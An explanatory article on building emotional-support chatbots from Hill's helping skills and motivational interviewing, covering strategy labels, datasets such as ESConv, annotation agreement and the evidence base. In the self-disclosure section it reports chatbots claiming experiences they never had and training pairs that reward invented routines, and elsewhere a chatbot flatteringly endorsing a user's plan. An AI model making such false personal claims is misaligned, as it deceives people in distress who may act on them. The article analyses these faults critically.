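# Training Emotional-Support Chatbots on Motivational Interviewing and Hill's Helping Skills

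## The two counselling models and why developers use them

An emotional-support chatbot converses in writing with a person in distress, aiming to ease the distress and help them cope. It falls short of psychotherapy. Most new ones run on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Such a model can write a kind reply without special preparation, but developers want it to do more than that, so they borrow methods from counsellor training, chiefly from two counselling models. Helping skills is a general three-stage model of counselling that Clara Hill, a psychologist at the University of Maryland, developed for teaching students. Motivational interviewing (MI) is a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for change instead of arguing for change. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick first developed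 it for people with drinking problems.

Many people already use chatbots for emotional support, whether or not the chatbots were designed for it. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study in the journal *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*, which found that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have used it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share is almost half. Both figures exclude adults who don't use generative AI, so the share of the whole population is lower. The people in the most distress seem to be the most likely to ask a chatbot for help, which increases the harm a bad answer can do.

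### One message, three replies

Suppose someone types: "My mum died in the spring. My friends keep inviting me out and I keep cancelling. I know I should go, but I can't face it."

A chatbot might answer, "I'm so sorry for your loss. Your feelings are completely valid, and you are not alone. Be gentle with yourself." This reply is unobjectionable, but apart from the word "loss", nothing in it depends on what the person wrote, and it would suit a divorce or a failed exam equally well.

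A supporter who follows Hill might write, "You dread being in a room full of people right now. What goes through you when you picture yourself there?" The supporter names a feeling that the message implies, asks about it, and offers no view on whether the person should go.

A supporter who follows MI might write: "Part of you can't face it, and part of you thinks you should be there. If you did go one evening, what might be good about it?" This supporter also reflects what the person said, but then asks a question that builds on "I know I should go" and encourages the person to say more in favour of going.

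The condolence may well seem the warmest of the three to a reader, but it would fail any check against either counselling model. Researchers call how closely a conversation follows its intended model fidelity, and how understanding a reply seems perceived empathy. Neither measures whether the person feels better the next morning. Much of the confusion about these chatbots comes from assuming that a good score on fidelity, perceived empathy or the person's later wellbeing implies a good score on the other two.

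### Hill's three stages

Hill divides helping into exploration, insight and action. *Training Undergraduate Students to Use Insight Skills* (Hill, Spangler and colleagues, 2014) describes the helper's goals in each stage and the skills used to reach them.

In the exploration stage, the helper builds a relationship, lets the client tell their story and helps them look at their thoughts and feelings. The main tools are open questions, restatements and reflections of feelings. *Psychotherapy Process in the Exploration Stage* (Goates-Jones, 2004), a thesis that Hill supervised, defines all three. An open question is one the client cannot answer with yes or no. A restatement repeats or paraphrases the content of what the client said, more briefly and clearly ("your mother doesn't acknowledge your successes"). A reflection of feelings also paraphrases, but emphasizes the emotion ("you feel apathetic").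 Restatements and reflections should both be short. Helpers may also disclose a feeling of their own.

In the insight stage, the helper helps the client understand why they think, feel and act as they do. The helper may challenge the client by pointing out a discrepancy in what they think or say, or interpret by suggesting motives the client has not put into words. The helper may also use immediacy, which means talking with the client about what is happening between the two of them, though this is an odd skill to expect of software. Hill and colleagues stress that all of these skills depend on the exploration skills, and that interpretation also requires some theory of how people's problems develop.

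In the action stage, the client works out what to do. The helper asks open questions about possible steps, gives information, mentions strategies that have worked for the helper, and offers direct guidance. The helper uses these skills in four kinds of work: relaxation, behaviour change, behaviour rehearsal, and decision-making.

The exploration stage comes from Carl Rogers, who held that a therapist should listen without judgement and follow the client's lead. The insight stage draws mostly on psychoanalytic and existential thought, and the action stage on behavioural and cognitive therapy. Hill does not want anyone to treat the stages as a checklist. Her students learn that several skills can serve the same goal and that how they deliver them matters a great deal.

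The order does have a reason, though. Goates-Jones puts exploration first because the client later builds a plan from what they have come to understand. Until the client has explored the problem, neither party knows what it is, so a helper who skips ahead gives advice for a problem they have imagined. Beginners often do this, jumping from the client's story to a solution and getting replies that start with "yes, but". *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), which adapts Hill's model for chatbots, adds that irrelevant advice, such as telling someone to go for a walk to relax before finding out what is wrong, can offend or even harm. The bereaved person in the example above already gets that sort of advice from friends.

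### Motivational interviewing

MI starts from ambivalence, which means both wanting and not wanting to change. A smoker knows that cigarettes are killing him and also that they get him through the afternoon. If a counsellor argues for quitting, the smoker tends to argue back and hears himself defend smoking. The MI counsellor tries to lead the smoker to make the case for quitting himself.

This requires close attention to change talk and sustain talk. Change talk is whatever a person says in favour of changing, such as a wish or a reason, and sustain talk is what they say in favour of staying as they are. In the message above, "I know I should go" is change talk and "I can't face it" is sustain talk. Ambivalent people often express both in one sentence, as here.

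The core skills of motivational interviewing (MI) are open questions, affirmations, reflections and summaries. An affirmation remarks on a real strength or effort ("you keep answering your friends, even when the answer is no"). Unlike praise, it points to something the person did. A summary brings together several things the person has said. Counsellors also use a technique listed as "ruler talk" in *New Doc on the Block* (Karve, Calpey and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI systems that deliver MI. The counsellor asks how important a change is on a scale from nought to ten and, if the person says "four", asks why it isn't a two, so that the person answers with a reason for change.

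Both models rely heavily on reflections. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) describes how MI sorts them. A simple reflection restates what the person said and adds little or nothing, as in "You keep cancelling." A complex reflection guesses at something left unsaid, as in "Going out feels like carrying on without her." MI also sorts reflections by whether they reflect change talk, sustain talk or something else, while Hill sorts them by whether they reflect feelings or content. The same sentence can therefore be a reflection of feelings in Hill's scheme and a complex reflection of sustain talk in MI's, so anyone labelling it for a training set has to know which scheme to use.

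MI does allow advice, but only with the person's permission. The counsellor might ask, "Would it be all right if I told you what has helped some other people after a loss?" If the person agrees, the counsellor offers the information briefly and then asks what they make of it. Asking permission gives the person a real chance to refuse, and the closing question lets them judge the information for themselves. Hill's model also guards against imposing advice, but by delaying it until after the exploration stage. An MI counsellor can give advice earlier than that if the person agrees.

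### When there is nothing to change

Counsellors can use Hill's model for any problem a client brings. MI aims at a change in behaviour, and a counsellor cannot identify change talk, its central idea, without knowing which change is in question. The 15 studies that Karve and colleagues reviewed show where people usually apply MI. Six concerned smoking, three other substance use and one stress, and the rest dealt with matters such as diabetes, diet and exercise, or reluctance to have a COVID-19 vaccine. The review included only systems that targeted a specific health behaviour, which itself suggests that the field sees MI as a way to change such behaviours.

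A mother's death gives MI no behaviour to change and no two sides to weigh. The MI reply in the example focused on the cancelled evenings because they were the only thing available to work on, and that may have been the wrong choice. Staying at home can be sensible a few months after a death, and a bereaved person who says "I know I should go" may be repeating the friends' opinion. A supporter who treats the remark as change talk and asks for more has taken the friends' side, and MI was designed to avoid taking sides. This argument rests on the purpose of the method and not on any trial, but MI's push toward change would be hard to defend when the person has not said that they want anything to be different.

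Loneliness suits MI in some cases but not others, and a supporter can tell which only by asking. Someone who wants to join a choir but dreads the first rehearsal has the kind of ambivalence MI is designed to address, while someone whose closest friends have all died has a loss that no amount of resolve can reverse.

Without its steering toward change, MI still includes open questions, reflections, affirmations, and the habit of asking before advising. These closely resemble Hill's exploration stage because both come from the listening that Rogers taught. A developer who wants MI in a general support chatbot can therefore either keep the listening and drop the pursuit of change talk, or have the chatbot find out whether the person wants to change something before it starts drawing out reasons for doing so.

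### What the evidence from human helpers supports

People can learn these skills. Hill and colleagues cite meta-analyses of the older programmes from which Hill built her model. The meta-analyses report effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. Microcounselling, which teaches one skill at a time, had an effect of 1.18 among undergraduates and 0.66 among graduate trainees. Robert Carkhuff's human relations training had an effect of 1.07 among graduates. A later review by Hill and Robert Lent found that watching someone demonstrate the skills helped trainees most in learning empathy and reflection of feelings (0.90), followed by feedback (0.89) and instruction (0.63). The review also found that combining methods worked better than using any single one.

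The same pages list many reasons to distrust those numbers. Most studies tested trainees on written or taped clients, and trainees respond differently to a tape than to a person. Researchers often measured the results with the same scales that the trainers had taught from. Samples were small, control groups were rare, and hardly any studies checked whether clients benefited. Hill and colleagues also remark that trainees can quickly learn to produce a grammatically correct approximation of a reflection of feelings, but that using the skill well with a client is difficult. That remark applies even more to a language model, which can easily produce the grammatical approximation.

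Studies of Hill's own programme come closer to real conversation. In a 2002 study by Hill and Kellems, students held helping sessions with volunteers from introductory psychology classes. By the end of the semester, the volunteers noticed more of the skills and rated both the relationship and the session more highly. In a 2008 study, the researchers also counted behaviour in the sessions. After exploration training, undergraduates used more exploration skills and talked less, and judges found them more empathic. Their confidence rose during the exploration weeks, fell somewhat during insight and peaked after action. These results are encouraging, but they come from the model's own author, and the clients were volunteers and classmates. The researchers also compared students with their earlier selves, so some of the gain may come from practice rather than the training.

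There is little evidence that using more reflections helps clients. Elliott and colleagues pooled 43 samples, with 2,710 clients, and found virtually no relation between the number of reflections and results in the session, after it or at the end of treatment. In an older tally of 14 studies, eight showed no association, five a negative one and one a positive one. Reflections of change talk and summaries did slightly better in the newer analysis, though not by enough to reach statistical significance. Earlier meta-analyses had found a moderate association, a correlation of .28, between outcome and therapist empathy, which is the overall quality of understanding rather than the number of reflective statements. That correlation accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in outcomes among clients.

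There are two good reasons not to conclude that reflections are useless. First, therapists do not use skills at random. A struggling client may get more reflections because they are struggling, and this alone can push a correlation to zero or below, an objection Goates-Jones discusses at length. Second, the experiments she reviews remove the therapist's judgement. In 1974, Barnabei had counsellors use only reflections of feeling, only open questions or only confrontations for ten minutes at a stretch. Clients' talk about their feelings did not differ between the conditions. This does not surprise Goates-Jones, since the counsellors had to make the assigned response whether or not it suited the moment.

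The other reason is that counting reflections does not measure their quality. Elliott and colleagues found no quantitative research that separated skilful reflections from clumsy ones. Their close reading of transcripts suggests that the useful unit is longer than a single statement. A client tries to make something understood, the therapist offers an understanding, the client confirms or corrects it, and the therapist adjusts. In one transcript, the therapist guesses wrongly about a client's self-criticism and misses signs that the client is about to disagree. A small rupture follows, but a coder would count the guess as a reflection like any other.

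Other results suggest that outcomes depend on the therapist using the skill. *Association of machine learning rated supportive counseling skills with psychotherapy outcome* used software to score therapists' skills. Therapists who asked more open questions and reflected more had clients whose symptoms fell further. But among clients of the same therapist, those who received more of these skills did no better than the others. Therapists who reflect more may also do other things well, or each therapist may give every client about as much as that client needs, in which case no pattern would show. The software's empathy scores were not associated with symptom reduction, which fits poorly with the meta-analyses of empathy.

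Goates-Jones's own study had modest results, consistent with the other findings. Clients were more likely to turn to their inner experience after therapists reflected feelings or asked about them, but the type of response did not predict how helpful clients rated it.

The evidence on advice fits Hill's ordering but doesn't prove it. *Advice, Suggestions, Recommendations* (Hill, Knox and Duan, 2023) reviewed seven studies with 327 clients. Advice had no clear immediate effect, and clients who watched the session back did not rate it as especially helpful or unhelpful. The later results were positive, but they mostly showed that clients had carried out the advice, not that they felt better. The immediate effect depended on the working relationship and on how much the client was collaborating before the advice was given, both of which exploration is meant to build.

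Karve and colleagues describe a strong evidence base for MI as a whole in primary care, mental health, addiction treatment and chronic disease management. Their assessment covers complete sessions by human counsellors, mostly aimed at changing a behaviour. It does not automatically apply to the separate parts of MI, and the meta-analysis of reflections, which drew much of its material from MI for substance misuse, suggests that it should not be extended to them.

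### Why developers borrow them, and how

Liu and colleagues turned to Hill's model because people are not naturally good at supporting one another, so the ordinary online conversations from which language models learn contain few examples of good support. To produce some, the researchers trained people on an adapted version of Hill's model. Hill's textbook, now in its fifth edition (Hill (2020)), is written for undergraduates and first-year graduate students, so it breaks the method into parts with names, definitions and examples, which is close to what a programmer needs. MI appeals to developers partly because clinicians often lack the time, training or reimbursement to offer it, as Karve and colleagues note, and software has none of those problems. MI also has an established scoring scheme, Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI), which developers can use to check transcripts.

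Developers have three main ways to build a counselling model into a language model. Prompting means giving the model written instructions along with the conversation, such as a rule to reflect the person's feeling before suggesting anything, and it leaves the model unaltered. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples, in this case conversations in which the supporter uses the skills, so that it learns to write similar replies. Preference optimisation means training on pairs of replies, marked to show which is better, so that the model learns to produce the preferred kind. A developer could pair the condolence above with the reply in Hill's style, mark the second as better, and do the same for thousands of other messages. Whoever marks the pairs has to decide what the better reply does that the worse one doesn't, and for that they need names for the things a supporter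 can do.

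## Turning a counselling model into a set of labels

Before training or checking a model on a counselling method, a developer needs a list of labels, each naming one thing a supporter's message can do. Researchers call these labels strategies. If the list leaves out a skill, the developer cannot request, count or reward it, though the chatbot may still use it by chance.

### Eight strategies from Hill's model

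Most later work on emotional support conversation uses a list of labels that Liu and colleagues wrote. They meant it for the support people get from friends, relatives and peers rather than professional counselling, and crowdworkers had to be able to learn it from an online tutorial. Those workers then held the conversations that make up ESConv, a widely used dataset.

The researchers kept Hill's exploration and action stages but replaced the insight stage with comforting, meaning support through empathy and understanding. They judged insight difficult and risky for people with little experience because it usually requires reinterpreting someone's feelings and behaviour. They also dropped skills they thought too difficult for an average person, such as challenging. This left seven skills, and they added an eighth label, "Others", for messages that fit none of them. The table gives the researchers'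 example of each label and its share of the 14,855 supporter messages in ESConv.

| Strategy | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Can you talk more about your feelings at that time?" | 20.9% |
| Restatement or Paraphrasing | "It sounds that you feel like everyone is ignoring you." | 5.9% |
| Reflection of Feelings | "I understand how anxious you are." | 7.8% |
| Self-disclosure | "I feel the same way!" | 9.4% |
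| Affirmation and Reassurance | "You've done your best and I believe you will get it!" | 16.1% |
| Providing Suggestions | "Could you try to take a few deep breaths?" | 15.6% |
| Information | Enough sleep before an exam helps students do better | 6.1% |
| Others | "I am glad to help you!" | 18.1% |

These shares show what briefly trained crowdworkers did, which isn't the same as what a good helper would do. Restatements and reflections, which are central to Hill's exploration stage, make up under 14 per cent of the messages, while suggestions and information make up almost 22 per cent. A model that copies these proportions will also copy the crowdworkers' tendency to favour advice.

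Some of the boundaries between labels are also loose. In a sample conversation from Liu and colleagues, the supporter's "I can see how that would make you frustrated" is labelled Restatement or Paraphrasing. But it names a feeling, as "I understand how anxious you are" does, and Hill would call both reflections of feelings. The label Affirmation and Reassurance combines two different acts. "You've done your best" credits the person's effort, while "I believe you will get it" is a prediction the supporter has no grounds for.

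### What goes missing with insight

The case for removing insight is strong. Even a trained therapist can interpret a client wrongly and cause a rupture, as in the transcript that Elliott and colleagues analysed. An ESConv supporter met a stranger once, in writing, for about 23 minutes on average, with no supervisor. Many interpretations made under those conditions would have been clumsy, and a model trained on them would make the same mistakes with everyone who used it. A bad interpretation can hurt someone who is already in distress, which is worse than missing the chance to offer a good one.

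Still, some people are in distress partly because of how they interpret events. Suppose nobody has answered the message a woman sent her friends this afternoon, and she writes that they have dropped her. Ten minutes earlier, she mentioned that one of them drove her to hospital on Sunday. With the eight strategies, a supporter can reflect her hurt, reassure her and suggest that she ring someone. A trained helper might ask her how the unanswered message and the drive to hospital fit together. An ESConv supporter could have asked that too, under the label Question, but "how are you?" has the same label. A developer who wanted to teach a model to ask the first kind of question couldn't use the labels to find examples.

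Liu and colleagues' list has a strategy for encouragement but none for doubt, and in one of their test conversations the trained chatbot seems to use encouragement instead. A person worn out by a friend's drinking asks whether to stop all contact for a while. The chatbot chooses the strategy Affirmation and Reassurance and answers, "I think it's a great idea! I would do it if I were you!" By definition, that strategy covers a person's strengths, motivation and capabilities, not their plans. The error is not surprising given the list, but a single exchange with a small model from 2021 can't show how often it happens.

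Removing the insight stage was the right choice for crowdworkers, but it is harder to justify when counsellors can write the examples, because Liu and colleagues based their argument on the supporters' inexperience. *RESCUE-BENCH* (2026), which covers support conversations with couples and families, already includes a similar label, "reframe", for a turn that changes the meaning of the problem. It takes its labels from the literature on couple and family therapy.

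A cautious developer could bring back only the safer part of insight, which is pointing out discrepancies. Interpreting someone's motives takes some theory, as Hill and colleagues say, but noticing that two statements conflict takes mainly attention. The developer could add a label for this and restrict it to cases where both statements come from the person's own messages, exploration has already taken place and the supporter phrases the point as a question. Liu and colleagues would probably object that even this takes professional judgement. Counsellors could settle this by reading a few hundred such replies from a current model.

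### Labels from motivational interviewing

Developers who prefer MI can start from an existing scoring scheme, MITI. Later researchers have adapted labels for written support from the version in Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2014), *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*. Welivita and Pu (2022), in *Curating a Large-Scale Motivational Interviewing Dataset using Peer Support Forums*, combined that version with an older one. They hired trained counsellors to label 17,261 sentences, some written by professional counsellors answering questions on the public website CounselChat and the rest by ordinary Reddit users replying to people in distress.

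Welivita and Pu's list has 15 labels. Five are neutral: closed questions, open questions, simple reflections, complex reflections and giving information. Four mark behaviour that MI favours: affirming, supporting, emphasising the person's autonomy and advising with permission. Another four mark behaviour that MI discourages: confronting, directing, warning and advising without permission. Welivita and Pu added the remaining two, Self-Disclose and Other, which are not in MITI.

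Liu and colleagues listed only things a supporter ought to do. Welivita and Pu also label faults, so a developer can use their labels to clean a dataset as well as describe it. They propose deleting confrontations and rewriting advice given without permission.

MI and ESConv differ most on permission. ESConv labels all advice Providing Suggestions. Under its definition, supporters should not tell people what to do, but the label doesn't record whether the person agreed to hear advice. Welivita and Pu give "You should simply scribble a note that reminds you to take a break" as an example of advice without permission. Advice counts as permitted if the person asked for it, or if the supporter adds that the person is free to disregard it.

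By that standard, 93 per cent of the advice from Reddit users and 77 per cent of the advice from professional counsellors came without permission. The counsellors' figure is high partly because on CounselChat they reply directly to a posted question, with no chance to ask permission first. Posting a question on such a site is arguably a request for advice, but the annotators mostly didn't treat it as one. Advice with permission and advice without permission were among the pairs of labels they most often confused.

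*Modeling Motivational Interviewing Strategies On An Online Peer-to-Peer Counseling Platform* (Shah, Holt and colleagues, 2022) applies 17 codes to 14,797 volunteer messages from live chats on 7 Cups, a service where volunteers with 30 to 60 minutes of training talk to people in distress. Thirteen of the codes came from MI manuals for scoring therapists. The researchers added the other four, including one for chit-chat and one for inappropriate messages such as "What are you wearing?", which the manuals' designers had little reason to expect.

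They also dropped the codes for warning, confronting and raising concern, because each occurred fewer than 50 times, too few for a classifier to learn from. Rarity is a good reason to leave a label out of a statistical model but not out of a safety check, since one confrontation can do more damage than many closed questions. A developer who needs the rare labels can write examples of them.

Shah and colleagues' final list contains "Persuade (with permission)" but no code for persuading without it. They also apply the code broadly. One of their examples is "If I can make a suggestion, you should just ignore it", in which the volunteer doesn't wait for an answer. Moyers and colleagues revised the wording of this code to make it clearer, so the difficulty of applying it isn't confined to chat.

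For anyone who wants MI itself, a bigger gap in all of these lists is that they label only the supporter, whereas MI depends on hearing change talk and sustain talk from the other person. Shah and colleagues met this problem with reflections. They count both "Life is hard" and a reply about how making friends takes some people longer as reflections, but expect the first to draw out sustain talk and the second change talk. *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) 2.5*, by Houck, Moyers and colleagues, is a suitable code book because it covers the client's language as well as the counsellor's. Without labels on the help-seeker's messages, a developer can teach a model to ask and reflect as MI does, but not to recognise what to reflect.

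### One exchange, two sets of labels

An invented exchange shows how much the schemes differ. A man writes, "I was laid off in March, and now I'm on my phone until three every night. It's the only time nobody wants anything from me." The supporter answers, "Those hours are the only ones that feel like yours. I was the same after I lost my job." The man replies, "I slept through a phone interview on Tuesday, so it can't go on." The supporter writes, "You sound scared that it will cost you the next job too. You could leave your phone in the kitchen at midnight."

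| Supporter's sentence | ESConv strategy | Welivita and Pu's label |
|---|---|---|
| Those hours are the only ones that feel like yours. | Restatement or Paraphrasing | Complex Reflection |
| I was the same after I lost my job. | Self-disclosure | Self-Disclose |
| You sound scared that it will cost you the next job too. | Reflection of Feelings | Complex Reflection |
| You could leave your phone in the kitchen at midnight. | Providing Suggestions | Advise without Permission |

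ESConv separates the sentence about the hours from the sentence about fear, because one concerns content and the other a feeling. Welivita and Pu's scheme groups them, because both add something the man didn't say. If the supporter had only written back "You're on your phone until three", the ESConv label would have stayed the same, but the MI label would have changed to Simple Reflection. A developer therefore can't tell from ESConv labels alone whether a model is adding meaning or just repeating what the person said.

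The advice about the phone is a good move in ESConv but a fault in MI. If the supporter had first asked whether the man wanted to hear what helps other people, and he had said yes, the MI label would have changed to Advise with Permission, but the ESConv label would still have been Providing Suggestions. So rewarding a model for producing the right ESConv strategy does not encourage it to ask first.

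For an MI counsellor, the most important thing the man wrote is "it can't go on". That is change talk, and the counsellor would have asked him to say more about it. The supporter offered a tip instead. Both schemes label the tip, but neither records the man's change talk or the supporter's failure to follow it up.

### Messages that do several things

Each of the supporter's messages in that exchange does two things, which is common. In ESConv, supporters chose a strategy and then wrote a message to match, sending several messages in a row to use several strategies. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn*, combined consecutive messages into turns and found that 2,525 of 13,767 supporter turns, about 18 per cent, used more than one strategy, including one that used seven. The true share must be higher, because some single messages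 also do two things under one label. In one of their examples, a supporter writes "I understand that can be very isolating" and then asks about family and friends, but the message is labelled only as Question.

Most earlier researchers had trained and tested models to produce one strategy and one short reply at a time. Bai and colleagues point out that this mixes two tasks, answering the help-seeker and continuing a supporter's turn that has already begun, without telling the model which one to do. They suspect this is part of why general-purpose language models had looked poor at emotional support.

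They redefined the task so that a model writes the supporter's whole turn, using a sequence of strategies. Six people with a background in psychology then rated replies to 25 conversations and preferred those from two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to those from the human supporters. However, the raters admitted that they gave higher scores to long, comprehensive replies, which models tend to write when they can use any number of strategies.

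It is less clear whether the extra strategies help. In *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations*, Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one model to use a single strategy per turn and two others to use several. GPT-5 played the clients in simulated conversations with each model and judged whether their distress had eased enough to count as a success. The single-strategy model succeeded in 13.9 per cent of 130 conversations. The two multi-strategy models succeeded in 17.7 and 16.2 per cent, which is five and three more conversations respectively.

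The rate rose to 40 per cent only after the researchers also trained a multi-strategy model to reason before replying and then rewarded it for matching the human supporters' strategies. The single-strategy model got neither kind of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the additional strategies. The human ranking, in which three annotators preferred the multi-strategy models, has the same problem. The improved models used several strategies in only about 8 per cent of their turns, compared with 19 per cent in the human test data.

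Bai and colleagues also found that, of the three models they trained on ESConv, the one that matched the supporters' sequences most often got the lowest ratings from people, and the one that matched least often got the highest. Several different sequences can suit the same moment, so a mismatch with the one a crowdworker chose isn't necessarily an error.

The simplest remedy is to label smaller units. Welivita and Pu labelled sentences, and Shah and colleagues allowed up to three codes per message. Either method would have kept all four labels in the table above, whereas one label per message would have lost two. If a developer needs exactly one label, a fixed rule at least makes the loss consistent. The rule in *RESCUE-BENCH* is to label an ambiguous turn with its most specific function and never default to a favourite general label. Under that rule, a message that sympathises and then points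 out a discrepancy would be labelled as pointing out a discrepancy, the part a developer would have most trouble finding again.

### Labels that trained people can't agree on

Welivita and Pu's annotators were trained counsellors, but in the first round two of them chose the same label for only 41 per cent of the sentences. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.34. The researchers then had the most consistent annotators settle the disputes, and kappa rose to 0.55. These judges saw the two competing labels and usually picked one, so the increase overstates how well people would agree working independently.

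The annotators most often confused complex reflections with giving information. They also had trouble telling affirmation from support, and unrequested advice from orders. Shah and colleagues measured agreement for each label on a similar scale and got 0.95 for open questions and 0.87 for closed ones, but 0.59 for reflections and 0.42 for persuasion. Annotators can easily recognise a question from its form, but to recognise a complex reflection they have to judge what the person had already said and whether the supporter added to it. A chatbot trained on these labels therefore gets more consistently labelled examples of questions than of reflections, the skill on which both counselling models rely most.

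ESConv avoids part of the problem because its supporters chose a label for each message before writing it. Reviewers later checked 2,545 of the labels, and the researchers changed 139. But the labels record what the supporter intended, and a message meant as a restatement can come across as something else.

A developer can merge labels when the difference between them doesn't matter. If the chatbot should never give orders or unrequested advice, one label for both is enough. Where the difference does matter, annotators need a rule they can check against the transcript, for example that advice counts as permitted only if the help-seeker agreed to it in an earlier message. They also need to see the earlier messages. Earlier messages can help classifiers too, but not for every label. When Shah and colleagues gave their classifier the five preceding messages, its accuracy score rose from 0.63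 to 0.78 for reflections and from 0.66 to 0.84 for persuasion, but fell from 0.68 to 0.39 for affirmations. One preceding message worked best on average. If annotators still disagree, the developer should keep both labels or leave the sentence out of any reward signal, rather than treat a judge's casting vote as the truth.

### "I feel the same way!"

Self-disclosure is a legitimate skill for a human helper. Among the peers in Welivita and Pu's Reddit sample, it is the most frequent of the 15 labels, covering about one sentence in six, compared with fewer than one in fifty among the professional counsellors. But when a chatbot says "I was the same after I lost my job", the statement is false because the chatbot has never had a job.

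Training on human conversations teaches chatbots this falsehood directly. In the conversation about the friend who drinks, Liu and colleagues' chatbot says, "I was in the same situation". For *DecoupledESC*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a set of preference pairs from ESConv. In one of their printed examples, a help-seeker who has lost the motivation to work asks what the supporter does to stay motivated. The preferred strategy is Self-disclosure, and the rejected one is Question, on the grounds that it doesn't tell the person what the supporter does. That is a fair criticism of a human supporter, but it trains a chatbot to invent a daily routine.

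In another of their pairs, the rejected reply claims that writing helps the chatbot release emotions it "may be bottling up". The explanation gives a lack of empathy as the fault and doesn't mention that the claim is untrue.

People in distress act on these statements, which makes it hard to defend them as a figure of speech, like a shop assistant's "I love that one". In a third conversation from the same dataset, the supporter describes getting through a job crisis, and the help-seeker asks, "How did you snap out of the situation, did you have some savings?" The help-seeker wants to use a method that worked, but a chatbot making the same claim would have had no method or savings.

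Leaving out personal disclosure may do little harm. Shah and colleagues compared volunteers' techniques with the ratings of 63,012 conversations and found no association between personal disclosure and satisfaction, whereas each additional reflection was associated with about 3 per cent higher odds of a good rating. These are correlations among human volunteers, so they don't establish whether a chatbot's users would miss the disclosures, but they give no reason to think that disclosure contributed much to satisfaction.

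Deleting the self-disclosure label isn't enough, however. Liu and colleagues' chatbot talked about itself even more without training on ESConv than with it, and false claims of experience also appear under other labels, such as "I would do it if I were you" under Affirmation and Reassurance. A developer therefore has to search the text as well. Liu and colleagues found that "my", "was", "me", "had" and "myself" are the words most typical of self-disclosure, so they make a usable first filter.

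Many of the sentences it catches can be rewritten as true statements about other people, such as "A lot of people who lose a job describe nights like that." Direct questions need their own examples, because removing disclosures from the training data doesn't teach the model what to say when someone asks for one. The model could tell the person who asked how the supporter stays motivated, "I'm a chatbot, so I don't have mornings to get through. What used to get you out of bed?"

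## Building the example dialogues

A list of labels is not enough to train a model, which also needs dialogues in which a supporter does what the labels name. Few counselling services can release recordings of real sessions, because clients spoke in confidence, so developers have used four substitutes. They pay briefly trained people to talk to each other, rewrite replies from public forums, have a language model convert existing counselling dialogues, or have the model write both sides of new ones.

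### Paying people to talk

For ESConv, Liu and colleagues wrote a tutorial of eleven short lessons, each with a sample excerpt and a quiz question, covering every stage and strategy. Only 425 of 5,449 applicants passed. They had 2,472 conversations with help-seekers, who had described a problem and rated their distress from 1 to 5 beforehand. The researchers dropped conversations that the help-seeker had left unfinished or that had fewer than 16 messages, which left 1,342. Automatic rules cut these to 1,053.

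Liu and colleagues kept a conversation only if the supporter met at least three of four criteria: a rating of 3 or more for understanding, a rating of 4 or more for relevance, messages averaging at least eight words, and a fall in distress of at least one point. A conversation that brought no improvement therefore had to meet the other three. Average distress in the conversations they kept fell from 4.04 to 2.14, which they take as evidence that the support worked, but the selection favoured conversations in which distress fell.

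The researchers checked all 130 such conversations by hand and concluded that most of these help-seekers had misread the scale, giving a high number for a good mood. They revised the scores in 92 per cent of the conversations and kept those. The explanation is plausible, and they checked it against the help-seekers' comments and their ratings during the chat. However, they looked for misread scales only where distress had apparently not fallen. Someone who misread the scale and felt worse would have appeared to improve, so this check would have missed them.

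If the 289 conversations that the rules rejected brought no change on average, the fall across all 1,342 would be about 1.5 points instead of 1.9. Assuming no change in the revised conversations as well would reduce it to about 1.3, and including the 1,130 abandoned or very short conversations on the same assumption would reduce it to about 0.7. The filter therefore exaggerates the improvement but probably doesn't account for all of it.

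It is harder to say that the supporters caused the improvement, because the study had no comparison group and people who start at 4 out of 5 have more room to go down than up. A quarter of the help-seekers described a past problem. All the help-seekers were paid, and the platform asked them after every two supporter messages whether the messages had helped them feel better.

The filter also removes many of the conversations in which support failed, so the training data has few examples of supporters noticing that their help isn't working and trying something else. The first release covers only depression, job crises, breakups, trouble with friends and academic pressure, which leaves out bereavement, the problem in the opening example.

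This method is also slow. At 22.6 minutes each, the 1,053 conversations took about 800 person-hours, not counting the tutorial, the surveys or the discarded chats. Developers can pay for better supporters. *KokoroChat*, a Japanese dataset that *AROMA* (2026) describes, pairs trained counsellors with crowdworkers in structured role-play. This avoids inexperienced supporters, but the clients are acting.

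### Rewriting forum replies

Forums offer far more text at almost no cost. Welivita and Pu collected about 1.2 million Reddit conversations from eight forums where people write about distress, including one for people with suicidal thoughts. These conversations average 2.66 turns, so most consist of a post, a reply and perhaps a thank-you, with nothing like Hill's exploration stage.

In *Boosting Distress Support Dialogue Responses with Motivational Interviewing Strategy* (2023), Welivita and Pu tested their proposal to rewrite advice given without permission. A rewriting model normally learns from pairs of sentences, in this case the same advice with and without permission. No such pairs existed, so they constructed artificial ones instead of paying people to write them, then fine-tuned Blender and GPT-3 to turn advice without permission into advice with permission. Automatic measures and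 human ratings both suggested that prompting and extra artificial data could produce good rewrites from few examples while preserving the original content.

A current model could do the same job from a written instruction, so the rephrasers are now mainly of historical interest. But rephrasing doesn't teach a model to ask before giving advice, however good the rephraser is. Suppose a reply says, "You should delete the app." A rephraser might produce, "If you're open to it, you could try deleting the app." This is more polite, and Welivita and Pu's scheme would probably count it as advice with permission, but the person still had no chance to say no. That would take a new turn in which the supporter asks and another in which the person answers. Editing single sentences can't add these turns, and someone would have to invent the person's answer.

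### Converting counselling dialogues

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent example of conversion in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*. They wanted to train Chinese models in MI, but the Chinese counselling datasets they found contained no structured MI. They searched four dataset-hosting websites, found five datasets and sampled 50 conversations from each. GPT-4 scored the samples for comprehensiveness, professionalism, authenticity and safety, and the researchers kept the two best datasets, CPsyCounD and PsyDTCorpus.

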